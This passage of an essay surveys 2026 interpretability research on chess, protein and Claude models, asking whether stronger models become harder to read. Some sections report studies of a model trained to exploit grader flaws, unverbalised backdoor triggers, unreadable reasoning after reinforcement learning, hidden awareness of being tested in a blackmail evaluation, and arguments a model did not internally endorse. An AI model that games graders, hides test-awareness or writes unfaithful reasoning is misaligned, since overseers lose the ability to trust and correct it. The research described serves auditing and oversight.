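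A larger study would still have a selection problem. The researchers looked only for concepts that a simple direction in the network's activity could represent, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Any concept too complicated to teach this way would have been excluded before a grandmaster saw it. The study can show that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but not what share.

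Schut and colleagues attribute the removal of 97.6% of the candidates to the rule for choosing students, which required an earlier version that usually disagreed with AlphaZero. Many candidates may have failed because the earlier versions already played the right moves, so the 97.6% doesn't measure the share that can't be taught.

The four pupils were about as close to AlphaZero's level as people get, and they still missed just over half of the new puzzles. An ordinary club player would probably have learned less from the same examples. The difficulty of understanding a superhuman network therefore depends on the interpreter's expertise, and it may be much greater in a field with no equivalent of a grandmaster.

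### Whether human concepts fade in later layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, interpret their results as evidence that stronger play makes a network less human. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. At four of its 18 layers, they trained probes for six concepts, such as knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre. The probes' accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers, but had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

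Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". This finding doesn't test Olah's curve, though it resembles the right-hand side, because the curve compares weaker models with stronger ones and layers 2 and 15 belong to the same network. To test the curve, researchers would have to probe networks of different strengths and see whether the concepts faded more in the stronger ones.

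Probe accuracy may also be low in late layers only because the network no longer needs the concept. Early layers have to identify what is on the board, while later ones have to produce a move. A knight outpost may influence the choice of move, but the network doesn't need to represent it after choosing.

The probes may also account for some of the low scores. The most flexible of the three types generally did worst, even though it had access to the most information, which suggests it had too few examples to learn from.

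The researchers also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. For example, the most successful type of probe fell from 84% to 72% accuracy for knight outposts. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of understanding principles.

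The same result could support the rise in Olah's curve, where models become easier to interpret as they grow more capable. The network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, at close to amateur level, and human concepts are harder to read from it there. But the probes were trained on standard positions, so they might have done worse on unusual ones whatever the network's skill. Training new probes on Chess960 alone didn't resolve this, because there were only 40 positions for each concept.

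Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found a way to vary skill without changing the network. He studied Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input. With its weights fixed, it can play like a beginner or a strong amateur. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much each one affected the score of a chosen move. He then calculated the average depth of the computation:

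average depth = sum of (layer × effect of its heads) / sum of all the effects

As the rating rose, the average depth increased for every type of move tested. For knight forks, where a knight attacks the king and queen at once, it increased by 0.88 layers in a network with only eight. The depth increased even for bad moves, which the network was less likely to choose at higher ratings.

Skill can therefore change where in a network a computation happens. If researchers probe the same layer in a weak player and a strong one, a concept that seems to have faded may just have moved to another layer. Litman didn't measure how easy the network was to understand, and Maia-3 can't test the predicted decline in interpretability because it imitates people. But probing for human concepts at each of the 19 rating settings would be a good test of the predicted rise.

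### Tracing how a network picks a move

Probes start from human concepts, but researchers can also break a network into features first and then interpret them. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this with a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program inspired by AlphaZero. This version's network plays at grandmaster level even without search. They replaced each of its main components with a more readable substitute that approximates the component's behavior using a small number of active features.

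Three chess players rated how consistent the features seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which type they were rating. Features that replaced the ordinary units averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the units themselves. Features that replaced the attention heads averaged 3.73. The network plays at grandmaster level, and the raters were much weaker, one with a rating of only a little over 1000, so people can evidently recognise many of its features without playing as well as it does.

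Lin and colleagues also checked features against exact rules. They described one feature as responding to enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. This was right 97% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature responded to 87% of the cases that fit the description. The descriptions of more complicated features were less complete. One feature seemed to detect a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen. Its description was right 72% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature responded to only 12% of such checks. The researchers suspect that features like this one follow a narrower rule than the one they wrote down, which would mean the network uses an unfamiliar version of a familiar concept.

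In one position, White could checkmate immediately with a queen move. The network gave this move a probability of only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced the low probability to a feature that detected one of White's pawns, which seemed irrelevant to the checkmate. When they switched the feature off, the probability of checkmate rose to 91%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect.

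They concluded that the network gave too much weight to the pawn's role in defence. This is closer to a confused concept than an alien one, even though the network plays at grandmaster level. A network can be near the top of the human range on average and still have a valley in some positions. The researchers also had a clear fault to look for, because anyone can see that checkmate is better. They would have had less idea what to trace if the network had preferred a brilliant move for reasons nobody could follow.

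The study also supports the simpler explanation for the results of Lomasov and colleagues. In deeper layers, the features that mattered for a move became concentrated on the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. By layer 14, these two squares accounted for nearly all of the important features' influence. The network calculates its final score for a move from those squares, which would explain why its late layers gather information there and drop the rest. The two studies used different networks, but both networks must produce a move, so the same explanation may apply to both.

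Lin and colleagues couldn't interpret every feature. They list several possible reasons, including errors in their readable substitutes and the limits of their own understanding of chess. They didn't compare the network with weaker or stronger ones, so the study can't show whether unexplained features become more common as networks get stronger. It does show that tools can recover a good deal of human-like structure at about the level where Olah expected interpretability to peak.

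### Proteins

Protein language models offer a test outside games. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and these models learn to predict missing amino acids much as other language models predict missing words. They train on sequences that evolution produced, not on human descriptions. Unaided people can't predict missing amino acids well, so even a small model is in a sense superhuman at it.

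In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a version of the model ESM-2 with only 8 million parameters, turning the 320 units in each of its six layers into 10,420 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what is known about proteins. The concepts include binding sites, where other molecules attach, and domains, which are sections of a protein with a recognisable structure or function.

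They combined precision, the share of a feature's activity that falls within the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5, and the way Simon and Zou counted recall made a large difference. One feature always activated on the same two amino acids in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains, so counting recall by amino acid would have given an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as covered if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raised the F1 to 1.

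On this measure, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, covering as many as 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original units in a layer matched one, covering 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a known concept, although hundreds still responded to particular types of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what the model learned. Like AlphaZero, the model found many human concepts without learning from people.

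But fewer than 20% of the features matched a concept in the database. Some of the others still activated consistently on similar parts of similar proteins. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) also reports features in protein models that are useful for prediction but have no known function, and suggests that they may point to undiscovered biological mechanisms. These features are some of the best candidates so far for concepts that a model has and people lack.

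A feature that matches no label may still represent a known concept. Simon and Zou found a group of features with no match in Swiss-Prot's list of labels and identified it as detecting glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes that biologists know well but the list lacked. They also used the features to find proteins whose database entries seemed to lack an annotation. Other unmatched features may be fragments of known concepts, or patterns that help with prediction but have no biological importance.

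To test for a decline, researchers could compare larger and smaller protein models against the same list of concepts. If the larger models predicted proteins better but a smaller share of their features matched the list, that would fit Olah's curve. The researchers would then have to show the unmatched features to biologists and run experiments, because a larger model might also have more features for things that biologists know but nobody has entered in the database.

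## Where the frontier models of 2026 sit

The strongest AI models of late 2026 are far ahead of human experts at some tasks and behind them at others, so they have no single position on Olah's horizontal axis. Since 2025, researchers have also interpreted some of what happens inside commercial models. Most of the models they studied are older than the ones now making mathematical discoveries, so the evidence about interpretability is hard to combine with the evidence about capability.

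### Uneven capability

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a forum analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On the problems that AI solved, the models have surpassed every human expert.

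Frontier models are clearly not ahead of experts at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by five percentage points, but that is too little to close the gap between the best model and people.

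Scores like these only place a model on the horizontal axis, which measures capability. Researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether its concepts are alien in algebra or confused about research proposals.

### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to follow a language model's computation from one step to the next. They train a large set of features to imitate the output of the model's ordinary units, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can affect every later layer. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

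contribution = (activity of the earlier feature) × (strength of its connection to the later one)

The contributions flowing into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can work backwards from the model's answer. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from error nodes, the researcher can explain five sixths of its input.

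*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

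These steps are crisp and familiar, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. By design, the method records what information attention heads move between words, but not why they move it. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically eliminates nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but still leaves tens of thousands of connections.

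The features are also imperfect substitutes. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often a small 18-layer model would still predict the same next token with features in place of its ordinary units. It did so on 50% of their test prompts. (They had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.)

A prompt that the method can't explain therefore need not involve a strange concept. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model wrote rhyming couplets, it had often picked the rhyme before starting the second line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the 30 million features may not have included one for the planned word.

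Feature dictionaries seem quite likely to be incomplete. Amodei wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covered at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

### A familiar concept in an unfamiliar form

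The tool can also break up a familiar concept. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line when it writes text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters it has used on the line.

The model represents this count as a position along a curve in its space of possible activity. Each token's length moves the position further along the curve, and attention heads then twist the curve to help predict the line break. Families of features each cover a section of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells in the brain, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

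Someone who examined these features one at a time might find a detector for lines of about 30 characters, another for about 35, and so on, and wonder why the model needed so many. Together they measure line length, like the markings on a ruler. Line length is an ordinary concept, but researchers took a long time to recognise this sort of structure because they were looking for straight directions. Strong models may store other familiar concepts in similarly unexpected ways.

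### Turning activity into sentences

A newer method describes a model's activity in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the model's activity at a single layer and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other tries to recreate the activity from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and score it with the same formula as the chess probes, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

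The researchers applied this method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and recovered between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variation in the activity. About half of this was easy to recover. Teaching the two copies with another model's summaries of the text, before the main training, was enough to recover 0.3 to 0.4.

The descriptions are somewhat related to what the model does next. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the description of Opus 4.6's activity mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activity, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference between them. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

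The 60 to 80% figure doesn't show that people can now understand that much of Opus 4.6, because the second copy is a large language model and can fill in much of what the description leaves out. If a description mentions Korean court records, for example, the copy can recreate whatever activity usually accompanies such records. That could include an alien concept that the description doesn't mention and no reader has identified.

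The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean history named a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

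The method has still been useful for auditing. The researchers gave an AI auditor a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Using the descriptions, the auditor could discover this motive without access to the model's training data. An auditor using a sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

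### The words a model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a third tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the model's final internal state changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged this table over a thousand prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then calculate

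word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activity at one layer, J is the average table, and W is the model's own last step, which turns its final state into a score for every word. The averaging matters because a pattern can promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. In a quiz about capitals, a pattern for France would promote "Paris". Over a thousand varied prompts, that effect should mostly wash out, while the tendency to promote "France" remains.

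The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They tried similar replacements on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as expected in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

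The researchers call the part of the activity that the lens can express with a few words the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active word patterns at once and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. This sounds like a poor result, but the readable part has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a further test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers represented the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then divided that representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. They swapped each part separately:

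| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word patterns | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The larger part therefore seems to work mostly by influencing the readable part. When the researchers instead removed the strongest word patterns throughout the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. An auditor looking for deliberate plans may therefore learn far more from the readable tenth than its size suggests, although a well-practised form of misbehaviour could bypass that part.

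The share of activity that people can read is evidently a bad measure of how much of the reasoning they can read. That share also depends partly on the tool. The lens searches for patterns tied to words, so it can't find a concept that has no word. A concept that takes several words, such as "prompt injection", shows up as separate pieces, and the lens doesn't show how they fit together.

The paper's name refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, and propose further tests. For the inverted U, it also matters whether the concepts themselves are similar. People and models could each reason with a small store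 of information shared across their internal systems, but fill it with different concepts.

### What the unread part contains

At least some of the unread activity is routine. The researchers compared the J-space with features from sparse autoencoders and found that the features outside it mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases, but it was in a form the lens could read only when the model was asked for the length.

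Natural language autoencoders suggest something similar. They recover most of the variation in activity, while the lens captures less than a tenth, so much of what the lens misses must at least correlate with things English can describe. This evidence is loose because the two methods measure different things and researchers mostly used them on different models.

Other parts might be confused in Olah's sense. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin shows that a capable model can keep a rough association even when it also has a cleaner method. A model could have millions of these shortcuts, each saving a little computation or correcting a few errors. Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how common they are, and a shortcut can be easy to interpret, as this one was.

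The best candidates for alien concepts are the places where a tool works but its output makes no sense. At some positions, the researchers can't relate the Jacobian lens's top words to the text. They don't know whether these words are noise from the averaging, reflect a concept with no single-word name, or reflect real content that they don't recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces little that anyone can read, and it is unclear whether the cause is the model or the lens.

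Replacing "France" with "China" usually changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent together, but replacing one small number word with another often had no effect. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, or the concept it uses for a small number may not match the word. Networks can represent numbers differently from how people do, as the modular addition network did when it turned them into angles.

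Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves differently when a secret trigger appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. The trigger wouldn't necessarily be alien, since it might be an ordinary phrase.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the boundary of the J-space offers a concrete way to study this remainder. On present evidence, it is safest to call most of it unexamined. Researchers who looked closely at unread activity have repeatedly found ordinary explanations for it, but they published the cases they could explain and may have set aside those that would have revealed the most about alien concepts.

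The choice of tasks matters even more. Tasks involving state capitals, spiders and rhyming couplets are easy for people, so they require only concepts people already have. The decline that Olah predicted should appear when a model does something people can't. One example comes a little closer to that. When Sonnet 4.5 read a protein's raw sequence of letters, the lens displayed the protein's biological function. The example shows that the conclusion was readable, but it doesn't show how the model got from the letters to the function, which is where an alien concept would be.

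### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might become harder to follow if stronger models think in less human ways, particularly after heavy reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing directly stops the model from drifting into shorthand that people can't follow.

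Natural language autoencoders show such drift on a small scale, though in descriptions of activity rather than in a model's own reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the copy that writes the descriptions, and rewarded it only for how well the other copy could reconstruct the activity from them. In early experiments that skipped the initial training on summaries, some runs produced text that people couldn't read, even as the other copy's reconstructions from it improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably make the finished version's descriptions unreadable too, though they haven't seen this happen.

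The text became garbled because readability earned no reward, not because the concepts were alien. Copies given the initial training conveyed the same kind of activity in readable English. A model's reasoning about something as simple as a shopping list could become unreadable for the same reason. So reasoning text that becomes harder to read after reinforcement learning is a problem for anyone monitoring the model, but weak evidence that its concepts have changed.

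Readable reasoning is also weak evidence that people can read the model's internals. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its internal activity referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions indicated this awareness in 4% of transcripts.

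The Jacobian lens revealed another kind of omission. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option, and its argument looked clear and sincere. Yet immediately after the forced choice, the word "BUT" was unusually strong in the lens.

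A model's text is partly connected to its internal computation. Some of the reasoning happens in the written steps. With the J-space suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Training a model to write differently can also change its internal computation. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. In later tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the lens, and the model's average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the score rose to 0.22.

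### Whether people can follow AI mathematics

AI-made mathematics is another indirect sign, and a fairly encouraging one so far. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that move points according to polynomial formulas. A determinant calculated from a function's derivatives measures how much the function stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, polynomial formulas can also reverse the function. To check a counterexample, a mathematician has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the function sends to the same place.

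In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the new counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something must have guided the search, and checking the formulas doesn't reveal what. A mathematician can confirm a result in minutes and spend much longer working out why it is true and how someone could have thought of it.

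The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain a more substantial new idea. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She presumably had to understand a good part of the proof to recognise this. The construction was unfamiliar but an expert could learn it, which is roughly what Olah expected on the early part of the downward slope.

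However, Olah's curve describes how interpretable a network's internals are, and a proof is only the network's output. Mathematicians routinely publish proofs without the hunches, failed attempts and mental pictures that led to them. Similarly, a move by AlphaZero is easy to write down and replay, but researchers took years to extract even a few of the concepts behind such moves. A network could find a construction using a concept no human has, then write the result in standard notation because its training rewarded that.

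Results also tend to be more readable in mathematics, because people posed these conjectures using their own definitions and a proof has to connect to those definitions step by step. OpenAI released a computer-checkable version of the Unique Games proof, written in a formal language that people designed. A superhuman system in a field without proofs, such as one that forecasts markets or designs drugs, could succeed without expressing its ideas in human terms. People could follow all of the mathematics that models produced in 2026 and still be unable to read the models themselves, and the reverse is also possible.

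### Competing placements

*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* placed large language models in the valley in 2022. The shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the three quarters of prompts that circuit tracing didn't explain, could support the same view of current models. But according to the capacity argument, models have confused concepts because they are weak, and a model is hardly weak in a domain where it outperforms every expert. The view is more plausible for the task of judging research proposals, although a low score on that task doesn't show what the model's concepts look like.

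Anthropic's description of its own models sounds more like the rising part of the curve. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude's internals have organised themselves in a way that resembles human minds, rather than being "a chaotic jumble of numbers". Anthropic doesn't place the models on Olah's graph, and its evidence for a trend is thin. The success rate for swapping concepts rose from 54% in Haiku 4.5 to 70% in the two larger models, and larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind on request. These results could mean that stronger models use human concepts more consistently, or only that they are better at answering two-step questions and following instructions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open how the J-space changes with model size.

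Circuit tracing, descriptions and the lens each produce a different kind of number, so nobody can combine them into a curve with a peak. Much of the progress from 2025 to 2026 also reflects better tools. One could still place these models near the peak, since they are close to human level at many everyday tasks and people can read some of their intermediate steps.

In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He was counting on better tools, so his bet doesn't require models to become easier to read. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also thought that AI was well ahead of interpretability and might become overwhelmingly powerful before the tools were ready.

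AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary published a month after Amodei's essay, argues that large networks have no simple mechanisms to find. It compares them to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. On this view, complexity makes networks more powerful and more opaque, so there is no reason to expect interpretability to rise as models approach human level. The commentary argues that if a short explanation could capture a model whose weights fill terabytes, the model could have been far smaller. A summary that leaves out rare cases is also least useful in those cases, which matter most for safety.

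Interpretability results up to 2025 gave this view some support. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said they were putting less effort into sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. In an earlier study, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The group of units they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

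The argument about length is strongest against the hope of explaining a model in a paragraph. Olah expected an explanation more like the source code of an operating system, so he could accept most of the argument. AI Frontiers also favours studying patterns across many units over tracing individual circuits, and the results of 2026 partly support this approach. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both read broad patterns of activity, but neither fully explains how the model produces them. They provide some useful understanding of large models, but they don't show that anyone can reverse engineer one.

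The case for a decline in interpretability rests mainly on expectation. Hewitt and colleagues thought the gap between human and machine concepts would widen as machines surpassed people. The chess and protein results include some concepts that may be unfamiliar to people, but neither establishes a downward trend. Mathematics is the most obvious place to look in 2026. A useful test would be to check whether the Jacobian lens produces unreadable words more often when a model works on a research problem than when it solves a school exercise.

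Frontier models may be hard to place on Olah's curve because its horizontal axis treats capability as a single scale. Pierucci and colleagues report the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki's view that machine and human intelligence can't be compared on such a scale, because a system can exceed people in some respects and remain different in others. If he is right, a frontier model may not have a single position on the curve. Drawing a separate curve for each skill wouldn't fully solve this, because a model working on a difficult proof also uses its concepts for grammar, arithmetic and what counts as a promising approach, and these could fall at different points on their curves.
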